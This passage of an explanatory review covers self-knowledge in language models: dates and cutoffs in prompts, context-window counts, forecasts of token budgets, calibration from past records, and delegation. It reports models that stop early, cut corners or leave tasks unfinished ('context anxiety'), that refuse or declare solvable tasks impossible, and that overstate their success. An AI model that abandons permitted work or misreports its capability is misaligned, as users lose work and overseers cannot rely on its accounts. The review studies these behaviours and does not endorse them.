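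Pretending to have an earlier knowledge cutoff is harder in one respect than working with the true one, because the model has to ignore facts it has learned, whereas with a true cutoff it only has to recognize that it hasn't learned about later events. If models fail at pretending, that doesn't show that telling them their true cutoff fails too.

### Dates that change answers for no good reason

Many open models get a knowledge cutoff and today's date by default. Their chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, often adds the date to the system prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested how this date affects six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They used questions whose answers don't depend on the date, such as mathematics, anatomy and programming tasks, and kept everything except the date fixed.

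They first compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026. For a typical combination of model and benchmark, switching between two of these dates changed 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Most of these changes cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only 2.3 points. In one case, they asked Llama-3.2-3B for the zeros of $x^2 + 1$ in arithmetic modulo 2. The model found none when the prompt was dated 10 February 2025, but correctly found $x = 1$ when it was dated 12 February.

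Moving the date forward by one day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once (4.2%). Neither change is a reason to answer differently. Small changes in the input seem to change answers that were already borderline. If a developer adds a cutoff line and three of fifty answers improve, the cause may be the same, so a test of a self-description should also count the answers that got worse.

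Zahran and colleagues then searched for dates from any year that would disrupt the models most. Some dates greatly lowered the two Llama models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points of accuracy on exam questions when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on exam questions with a date in 1941, and 20.8 points on a test of following instructions with a date in 1963.

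Many of the lost answers were refusals. Some were generic, but in others the model objected to the date or wrote that its knowledge had stopped in 1963. Both Llama templates print a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the date, so the researchers changed that line for Llama-3.2-3B to see how much it contributed.

| Cutoff line in the prompt | Accuracy lost on exam questions, dated 1941 | Accuracy lost on following instructions, dated 1963 |
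|---|---|---|
| December 2023, as in the template | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Cutoff moved to 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Cutoff moved to 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |

Removing the line got rid of most of the loss. Moving the cutoff to 1900, before the prompt's date, worked about as well. This suggests that the model was reacting to a date before its own cutoff, but moving the cutoff to the year 3000 also reduced the loss, even though the prompt's date still came before it. Each figure comes from 96 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. It's safer to conclude only that the cutoff line contributed to the refusals.

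Under the 1941 date, the model's accuracy on exam questions fell by 18.8 points when it wrote a reply, but by only 5.2 points when the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. As with GPT-5 and the pretended dates, the model's replies had changed more than its knowledge. But here the model gave fewer right answers, on questions about algebra and anatomy that have nothing to do with a 2023 cutoff.

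Developers are unlikely to tell a model that it is 1941, and none of the dates between 2024 and 2026 that Zahran and colleagues scored caused a statistically significant loss. The other four models also had cutoff lines in their templates and showed no significant loss, even with the dates the search had picked for them. So a cutoff line isn't harmful in itself. The Llama models had probably learned to associate mentions of a cutoff with declining to answer, and an odd date was enough to trigger this.

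### True dates and outdated answers

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of telling a model the true date. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. The researchers asked 67 models which province various places belong to. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of the changed places when the question mentioned the reform.

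Most of these 20 didn't use this knowledge on their own. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of them gave only the new province for at most 11% of places whose old province had disappeared. They usually gave the old province, with no sign of doubt.

With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the places in a follow-up test, even though the system prompt included today's date, which showed that the reform was already in force. With reasoning turned on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did so for 70% to 78%. Putting the date in the question worked much better. When a question began with "As of" and the current month and year, seven of eight models with reasoning turned on never gave the old province alone.

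Models may treat a date in the system prompt as background and a date in the question as part of the user's request. This is only a guess, but it fits the finding that, with reasoning turned off, the models still gave only the old province 69% to 99% of the time when the date came from a software tool or an earlier turn in the conversation.

The system prompt helped one model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, whose template gives both a knowledge cutoff and today's date. With both in the prompt, the model gave only the new province for 55% of the changed places, compared with 9% without them. When Phan and Nguyen replaced today's date with one from before the reform, the model gave the old province 99% of the time, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the date.

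Vietnam also left 11 provinces unchanged, so the researchers could check whether the models used the date selectively. A model that had merely learned to treat every address as outdated would start giving wrong answers for places in those provinces. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 did this, losing 18 to 21 points on unchanged places when the question contained a date or mentioned the reform. Scores for DeepSeek's models, GPT-6 and GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 3 points. For these models, the extra line corrected the outdated answers and left the others almost unchanged. A good self-description should affect a model's confidence in the same selective way.

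This is encouraging, but these models had already learned about the new provinces and only had to be prompted to use them. A cutoff statement has a different purpose when the event happened after training and the model has nothing to recall. The right test would give models their true cutoff and today's date, leave both out in a control condition, ask about events on either side of the cutoff, and compare confidence and accuracy. Published experiments that do this are hard to find. Phan and Nguyen cite earlier work in which adding a line with the date and cutoff brought mostly small gains, but that work also used facts that had changed rather than events that happened after training.

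How much a true cutoff could help probably depends on the model. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, every question came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. After their last measured drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99%, which leaves little for a cutoff statement to improve. The small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% and gpt-oss-120b 32%, so they have much more room to improve. But gpt-oss-120b may not act on a date even when it has one. It put its own cutoff at September 2021, yet declined only 6% of questions about events between early 2021 and September 2023, a period mostly after that cutoff.

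## Telling a model how much memory it has left

A model's knowledge cutoff stays fixed, but the free space in its context window shrinks as it works. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the window to working memory. The window holds the system prompt, the conversation, documents, tool results, and the reply the model is writing. Most of Anthropic's recent models have room for a million tokens, and some older ones have room for 200,000.

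The software around the model determines what happens when the context window fills. Some chat apps drop the oldest messages. Anthropic's programming interface (API) rejects a prompt that is too long and cuts off a reply that reaches the limit. Developers can avoid this with compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary.

Models also start to perform worse before the window is full. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports this for five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, even when they could find everything they needed in the text. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that in long web searches, long contexts led models to answer too early and with little certainty. It can therefore make sense for a model with a nearly full window to finish soon, even if the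 rest of its work would fit.

Some systems tell the model how much space is left in its context window. Anthropic's API gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a few other models the size of their window at the start. After each tool call, it adds the current token count, such as 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining.

Unlike a general warning, a count of remaining tokens is exact and changes over time, and the model can act on it by saving notes or skipping optional steps when space runs low. The system supplies the count, but the model has to estimate how many tokens the task still needs. With 30,000 tokens left, it should stay confident about finishing a task that needs 10,000 and become doubtful about one that needs 60,000. The count can produce this differential shift only if the model can tell the two tasks apart.

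### Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

In September 2025 the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the model raised Devin's overall test scores by 12%, but it also behaved oddly near the end of its context window. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it summarized its work unprompted, cut corners and left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of space left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, yet gave precise figures. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", without implying that the model feels anything.

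Cognition fixed this by turning on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model went back to working normally. It could still use only 200,000 tokens, so the fix had changed only its estimate of its limit.

The model worked better when it overestimated its space, which counts against the idea that accurate self-descriptions help. The result also suggests that the length of the conversation wasn't the only cause, since the cap on length hadn't changed. But this is an early observation by one company about one model, and Nolan gives no success rates for either setup.

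It's also odd that Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its remaining space, since Anthropic's API supplies the exact number. Cognition's setup may have lacked the updates to that number, or the model may have made its own estimate between them. In June 2026 Anthropic said the count was meant to keep Claude working until the very end instead of guessing how much space remained, which is the opposite of what Cognition saw.

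Anthropic's engineers saw the same early stopping in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says compaction didn't solve it because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The engineers instead cleared the context window and started a new agent with notes from the old one. The early stopping disappeared when they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says these resets had become "dead weight".

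Anthropic has also changed what it tells developers to put in prompts. Its 2025 guide included a sample prompt instructing Claude to save its progress and never stop early to save tokens, because compaction would let it continue indefinitely. Its later guide for Claude Fable 5 advises developers not to show the model a count of remaining tokens. If they must show one, they should add that the model has plenty of context left and should continue. Most of Anthropic's newer models no longer receive the automatic count.

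Hiding the count doesn't guarantee that a model will finish its work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts as an issue for Claude Haiku 5.5, which doesn't get the automatic count, though the cause may be different for that model.

### Giving up on a puzzle

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested whether models give up on problems they could solve because they misjudge how many tokens the solution needs. The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so the researchers knew the minimum length of each answer. They gave six models 270 puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and asked them to write out every move. The prompt didn't mention a token limit.

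Another model then searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers counted a failure as context anxiety if the tested model made such a statement and abandoned the puzzle. The last two columns of the table show whether the longest answers would have fitted, based on the paper's estimate of about 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

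| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Tokens needed to write out 12 disks | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% | about 102,000 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% | about 53,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | about 53,000 | 60,000 |
| o4 Mini | 20% | about 53,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | about 102,000 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | about 53,000 | 65,536 |

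Igbinedion and colleagues describe all the puzzles as within the models' limits, but by their own estimate a 12-disk answer was too long for both Claude models and would have left DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 only about 7,000 tokens for reasoning. The estimate must be rough, because Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles. Still, Sonnet 3.7's statements that a 12-disk answer was too long were probably correct, and the 12-disk puzzles account for about a third of its failures.

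The shorter puzzles are better evidence of a mistake. With 10 disks, even an answer from Claude would take only about 26,000 tokens. Among runs by the same model on puzzles with the same number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the model said the answer would be too long. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a model that stops writing moves can't give a correct answer. When those runs did produce correct answers, they used about 2,300 more tokens (54%) than other correct runs. On a second task, finding routes through grids, runs with such statements were also less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter.

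The evidence that models give up because they misjudge the answer's length is weaker. In runs where models said the answer would be too long, they overestimated its token count by 24% on average, while in the other runs they underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers got these estimates after the model had finished, by showing it the solution and asking for a count. A model that gives up writes a shorter answer, which could by itself change the ratio of estimated to actual tokens. Asking for a forecast before the model started would be a better test.

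The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such statements. On 7-disk puzzles, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. The model had nearly always been right to expect failure, though its reason for giving up was wrong, since a 7-disk answer needs fewer than 2,000 tokens. Training mostly replaced early failures with longer ones, and some wrong answers ran to 38,000 tokens.

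### Estimating the remaining cost

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for forecasts partway through tasks. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), searches for information, software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then replayed it up to each step and told the model how much it had used so far. The model then gave a range for how much more it would need or declared the task impossible. Because the forecasts were made during replays, the tokens they used didn't count toward the task's total.

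On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On successful runs, their estimated ranges contained the true amount at most half the time, and usually much less often. The overestimates that Igbinedion and colleagues found came only from runs in which the model had said the answer would be too long, so they don't contradict this result.

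The models also predicted failure late. On runs that would fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they changed their forecasts mainly in the last fifth of the budget. By then the count of remaining tokens is itself a strong clue, because a run with an unsolved puzzle and 10% of its tokens left will probably fail.

Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that the forecasts could save a lot of tokens if a system stopped each run as soon as the model declared it impossible.

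| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms at steps of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The last column understates the harm, because a successful run with many steps has many chances for a false alarm. But stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so the models declared failing runs impossible much more often than successful ones. In coding tasks, by contrast, confidence dropped by about the same amount whether or not the work would succeed.

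It isn't clear how much of this came from the count, because every question included the usage so far. One comparison suggests that models sometimes did little more than simple arithmetic. If an agent has spent $C_k$ after $k$ of $T$ turns, a straight-line forecast of the remaining cost is

$$\hat{R}_k = \frac{C_k}{k}\,T - C_k$$

The formula predicts that an agent that has spent \$60,000 by the halfway point will spend another \$60,000. In the warehouse task, the models usually predicted storage space more accurately than the formula did, especially early on, but for money the formula was often about as accurate.

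Training improved yes-or-no forecasts much more than estimates of token use. A small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether a Sokoban puzzle was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, its estimated ranges for token use contained the true value 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Ranges 1,000 tokens wide could contain it more than 90% of the time, but they were too vague to be useful for puzzles with a 2,500-token budget. Longer training also made the model predict success less often overall, which may explain some of its improvement on failing runs. Some versions trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, called every task impossible.

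### Training agents to use a budget

A count can also describe a token limit that a developer has set. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that shows Claude how many tokens it has left for a task. The countdown doesn't enforce the limit, so Claude can go over it to finish an action. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that Claude might refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget was clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Stopping makes sense if the limit is real, but if a developer subtracts the same tokens twice, the countdown will show fewer than are left and Claude will stop too early.

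Models may also need training to use such a countdown well. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and most of their tasks involved writing code to operate simulated apps. The budgets limited tokens, calls to the apps or the number of steps. Without further training, the models struggled to finish tasks within budget despite the updates.

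The researchers then trained several versions, all of which received the same updates. One was rewarded only for completing the task. The others also lost reward for overspending, and they completed more tasks within budget and overspent less often. The gain therefore came from the penalty, which gave the agents a reason to use the updates. The penalized agents also adjusted their spending to the difficulty of the task and to budgets that hadn't appeared in training, so they had learned more than a fixed habit of stopping early.

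The choice of penalty still affected how readily the agents gave up. Under one rule, an agent scored −1 for going over budget, even if it completed the task, and 0 for failing within budget, so it could score higher by giving up than by finishing over budget. This rule generally kept the most runs within budget. A penalty that grew with the size of the overrun most often gave the highest rate of success within budget.

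The evidence that models can learn to act on a remaining-token count is so far stronger than the evidence that the count improves their estimates. Lamb and colleagues measured token use and success, not forecasts, and the forecasts in BAGEN stayed too optimistic even when models had an exact usage figure. Some of the earlier stopping was selective, which makes it more useful than a general loss of confidence. To isolate the effect of the count, researchers could give a model the true count, a false one or none, and ask it before it continues to estimate its chance of finishing. The true count should change the estimate mainly on tasks that might not fit in the remaining tokens.

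### Forgetting between sessions

Long projects often don't fit in a single context window, and a new session starts with no memory of the last one unless the system has saved something. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of work at Anthropic, describes two resulting failures. Some agents try to do too much in one session and run out of space, leaving half-finished code without notes. Later agents see the progress and wrongly declare the project finished.

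A model that is told, accurately, that it will forget the current session can prepare by writing down what it has tested, what still fails and what comes next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Claude choose what to keep, for example by writing summaries. The notes matter more than the warning, because an agent told only that it has forgotten something still can't tell which tests were skipped in the earlier session.

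These are reports from engineers, not controlled comparisons between agents that were told they forget and agents that weren't. A fair comparison would give both groups the same saved notes, then ask each new agent which parts of the project are finished. If the reminder helped, agents would recheck the parts with no test recorded in the notes, rather than doubt completed and unfinished parts alike, as they would if it only made them more hesitant.

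## Showing a model its own record of successes and failures

A model that starts a new session without notes has no record of how well it did in earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that current models generally have no built-in way to track their past performance. A developer can record the model's grades and put them in the prompt. This should be the most informative true thing she can tell the model about its limits, because it gives the actual error rate. "You can be wrong" is equally true of a model that errs on 2% of questions and one that errs on 60%. Breaking the record down by type of task also shows where the errors fall.

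### What to do with a record of 65%

Suppose a model reads that it got 65% of similar questions right. If it knows nothing else about the next question, it should state 65%. Usually it has some other evidence, such as whether the topic is familiar. Say the topic is familiar in 80% of the cases where the model is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. The record gives odds of 65 to 35, and a familiar topic doubles them:

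$$\frac{0.65}{0.35}\times\frac{0.80}{0.40}\approx 3.7$$

Odds of 3.7 to 1 equal a probability of 79%. On an unfamiliar topic, the second fraction becomes 0.20/0.60, and the probability drops to 38%. These two confidence levels average 65% over all questions and give an AUROC of 0.70.

If the record had been 40%, the same reasoning would have given 57% and 18%, and AUROC would still be 0.70. Changing the base rate shifts the model's confidence but keeps the order of the questions, which depends on the evidence from each one. A single overall figure should therefore improve the model's calibration without changing its discrimination, unless reading the figure leads the model to use evidence it had been ignoring.

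Breaking the record down by subject can also help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If the 65% consists of 85% on history and 45% on chemistry, with equal numbers of each, a model that gives the subject's figure as its confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.72 without any insight into its own answers. But figures from smaller groups are less precise. A rate of 65% measured on 50 answers has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Splitting those answers evenly among five subjects widens the margin for each subject to about 30 points.

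### Replaying fifty scored answers

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, a method first released as the Credence Calibration Game, had models build up a record by playing a game. The model answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with four options each. (One asks which country drinks the most tea per person. It's Turkey.) The model also stated a confidence $c$ between 25% and 99%, and the game scored it:

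$$\text{right: } 30\log_2(4c)\qquad \text{wrong: } 30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

An answer given with 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. A model always gets its highest expected score by stating its true probability of being right. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time can expect about 15 points per question if it states 65%, 11 if it states 83%, and a loss of 27 if it states 99%.

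After each answer, the game reported the score, the running accuracy and the average confidence. It added "You are currently overconfident" whenever average confidence was more than five points above accuracy. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B finished with about 65% accuracy and 83% average confidence.

The researchers then placed the whole record before every new question and told the model to study it and adjust. For each round, the record listed the model's chosen letter, the correct letter, the model's confidence and the score, but not the question text. The record therefore showed whether a model's 90% answers had done better than its 60% answers, but not which topics it had got wrong.

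Fang and colleagues tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics. The full method also told the model to reason step by step, so they tested each part separately. These are averages over all models and subjects:

| Added to the plain prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
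| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The paper's main result is a 58% cut in ECE from the first row to the last. Most of that cut came from the reasoning. Llama solved 13% of the mathematics problems under the plain prompt and 85% with reasoning, so high confidence became much more appropriate. The record alone cut ECE by about a tenth. Adding the record to reasoning cut ECE by about a fifth and lowered AUROC slightly.

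The small overall rise in AUROC from the record alone came from Llama and Gemma-3-27B, which had started near 0.56. AUROC fell for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which had started at 0.72. With reasoning, the record lowered AUROC for three of the four models. These results are roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic above if the record acts as a base rate, which improves calibration but gives little or no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

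The effect did transfer to new subjects. Although the game covered only misconceptions, adding the record to reasoning lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Without reasoning, the record lowered ECE in 11 of the 12. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on mathematics, where the model had been almost perfectly calibrated and ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.049. Fang and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the record captures a stable tendency of the model. That may be right, but most of these models started out overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence would also have lowered ECE on new subjects.

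Two further tests make me-too explanations of this sort more plausible, because the details of the record seemed to matter so little. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, even though ten answers can't establish a model's accuracy to within 30 points. The researchers also tried a different scoring rule, under which a right answer earns $c-0.25$ and a wrong one loses the same amount. They describe it as another rule that rewards honesty, but it isn't one. If the true probability of being right is $q$, the expected score is

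$$(2q-1)(c-0.25)$$

so a model with a better than even chance should always state the maximum. This rule rewards overconfidence, yet it raised ECE by only 0.011 on average compared with the original. The models were probably responding to the running averages and the verdicts, which stayed the same, and hardly at all to the scores.

The verdicts are also crude. A model that says 80% on its first question and gets it wrong is told that it is overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always said 65% would finish 50 rounds with the wrong verdict more than a third of the time.

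Fang and colleagues argue that a full replay preserves information that a single summary figure would lose, but they didn't test a summary. They also didn't use a false record or another model's record as a control. They left out statistical rescaling because it requires graded answers, although the game also requires them.

### Nine contracts

Better-calibrated confidence estimates are of limited use if the model's decisions stay the same. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested both calibration and decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, without showing them any record of past results. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident and better at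 telling the tasks apart, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It received nine contracts in a row, estimated its chance of success on each, and accepted or declined it. The model earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier contracts, programs and outcomes stayed in the conversation, so the model built up a record. The system prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

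Half of the contracts were solvable by design. The researchers took 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and arranged them in sequences covering all $2^9=512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models that came out later. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

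Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average prediction was still above 50% at the ninth contract. AUROC rose only slightly for most models, didn't rise for Sonnet 3.5, and fell for several smaller models.

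A model can earn more without getting any better at recognizing what it can do. In an invented example, a model is offered 100 contracts, each of which earns \$1 if it succeeds and loses \$1 if it fails. It gives a 95% chance of success to 35 solvable and 15 unsolvable contracts, and 75% to the other 15 solvable and 35 unsolvable ones. It accepts anything above 70%, so it accepts them all and earns nothing. After a few failures, it lowers every estimate by ten points. It now declines the contracts it had put at 75% and accepts the other 50, earning \$20 from 35 successes and 15 failures. Its average estimate is still 75%, although only half the contracts are solvable, and its AUROC is 0.70 both before and after.

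The model could already rank the contracts well enough to make a profit before it saw its record. The record only lowered its estimates enough for that ranking to affect its decisions. A uniform shift can therefore increase profit, but it has to be about the right size. If the model lowered its estimates by another 20 points, it would decline every contract and earn nothing again.

Someone indifferent to risk would accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. A threshold of 70% means that losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues estimated these thresholds from the models' decisions and found that all the models were averse to risk, which is why a modest fall in confidence caused a large fall in acceptances. I am less sure that the high thresholds reflect risk aversion, because the system prompt had told the models to decline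 any contract they weren't confident about, which would raise the threshold by itself.

The models mostly kept to their thresholds, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models don't use stated confidence to decide when to abstain. But the contract prompt required the estimate and the decision on the same line, which makes it easy to keep them consistent.

The contractor's record was also incomplete, because it included outcomes only for the contracts the model accepted. A model that declined a task it could have solved got no feedback showing the mistake. This hardly matters over nine contracts, but over hundreds it could lead a cautious model to keep declining tasks it could solve.

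### Experience without grades

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every step. The models saw their own progress but no grades. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first improved AUROC. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and AUROC dropped below where it had started. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

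*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on tasks ranging from football predictions to Pictionary, and likewise concluded that the chatbots couldn't consistently adjust their confidence based on experience.

Newer models are still overconfident, and seeing their own record could help correct this. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success before attempting tasks in a computer terminal, without seeing a record of past results. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

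### Feedback on particular failures

Feedback after each answer can also give a model a running record of its successes and failures. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a memory test. The models read some word pairs and completed others with a word of their own, then had to recall which words were theirs. Without feedback, they correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. When the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right, both figures were about 57%.

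The average of the two figures barely changed, so the models had mostly become more likely to call a word their own. Feedback also lowered their confidence and, in most of them, weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. After the researchers controlled for other factors, confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B responded to feedback by systematically swapping the two answers.

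Seeing a failure can make small models more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines agents whose failed tool call stays in the conversation. In a large fraction of the test cases, the failed call became the model's most likely next action, which it had never been before the failure. The models tend to copy text already in the conversation. The correct call usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value, so it also became more likely, but by less than the failed call did. Showing such a model its past mistakes in full may therefore lead it to repeat them.

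*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested whether a written account of a failure helps on the next attempt. Agents that had failed a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts retried it from the same starting position with their history cleared, with their ordinary history, or with a structured account they had written of what went wrong and what to try next. The account didn't improve completion. However, the main comparison had only 72 retries, and when the researchers repeated 15 of them, eight ended differently, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The agents also had to guess why they had failed, and a wrong guess could mislead them on the next attempt.

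### Records broken down by skill

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a detailed record to decide which work to delegate. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, worked on research questions, customer service and software function calls. Each could delegate part of a task to any of the other ten. The researchers had measured every model on up to seven skills, using a separate fifth of the tasks, and written the results on cards.

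Opus 4.7's card lists scores of 82% on following company policy, based on 11 cases, and 55% on handling long inputs, based on 22. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 95% for the first and from 35% to 73% for the second. The card also labels numerical computation a strength at 79% and keeping track of a conversation a weakness at 78%, so a model that relied on those labels would be acting on a one-point difference.

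Some models got only the names of their peers. Others got descriptions of their peers in the prompt and could look up the full cards. These descriptions were based on public claims, measured pass rates or summaries by two outside models. In a final condition, models could look up the measured cards but had no descriptions in the prompt. Gao and colleagues checked how often a model delegated to the peer with the highest measured pass rate on the relevant skill. The last column is calculated from the other two.

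| Information about peers | Delegations scored | Sent to the best peer | Number sent to the best peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 48 |
| Public claims in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 17 |
| Measured pass rates in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 52 |
| Outside models' summaries in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 36 |
| Measured cards on request only | 122 | 29.5% | 36 |

Choosing at random would find the best peer about 10% of the time. Giving models cards on request doubled the share of good choices compared with giving them names only, but the number of good choices fell from 48 to 36. The share rose because the models made far fewer poor delegations. An instruction may explain part of that drop, since every condition except the first also told the models not to delegate without good reason.

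The measure is also a little circular, because the figures on the cards determine which peer counts as best. A model could score 100% by identifying the relevant skill and following the cards, even if the figures were mostly noise. Even with the cards, the models failed to pick the best peer at least 70% of the time.

Better choices of peer didn't improve average task results, which were about the same in all five conditions. Gao and colleagues estimate that ideal delegation would have added 15 to 31 percentage points. Models rarely delegated in customer service, which limited the effect any card could have there. On the research questions, results differed widely between models. Cards on request raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 41% to 57% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.5 points. Each model took each test only once.

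The prompt described the other ten models but not the one reading it, even though that model was instructed to delegate when a peer's pass rate was materially higher than its own. A model could see that a peer had passed 82% of the policy cases, but it had to compare that figure with an estimate of its own pass rate, which most models set too high. Adding a description of the model itself to the prompt would give it its actual pass rate.

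## Training self-knowledge into a model

A developer can train a model on its track record instead of describing that record in every prompt. The training data can be text about the model, such as "this model often gets chemistry wrong", or the model's own answers, graded right or wrong. Pres and colleagues distinguish training that changes a model's self-descriptions to fit its behaviour from training that changes its behaviour to fit its self-descriptions. For a weakness such as poor chemistry, only the first is useful, because it makes the model's self-description more accurate, while the second would just teach the model to do chemistry badly.

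### Training on descriptions

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can pick up a behaviour from descriptions alone. The researchers trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, both now old models, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The text said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, for example, but included none of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked questions in English under each chatbot's name and checked whether the model behaved as described.

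When training used only one sentence to describe each chatbot, repeated many times, the largest GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, hardly more than the 2% without training. With 300 rewordings of each description, the best score rose to 17%. When the question named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best score was 9%.

The models were much better at recalling a description than at acting on it. Even the smallest ones learned to state a chatbot's task almost perfectly. So a model trained on a document about its limits could recite them when asked but fail to apply them when answering other questions.

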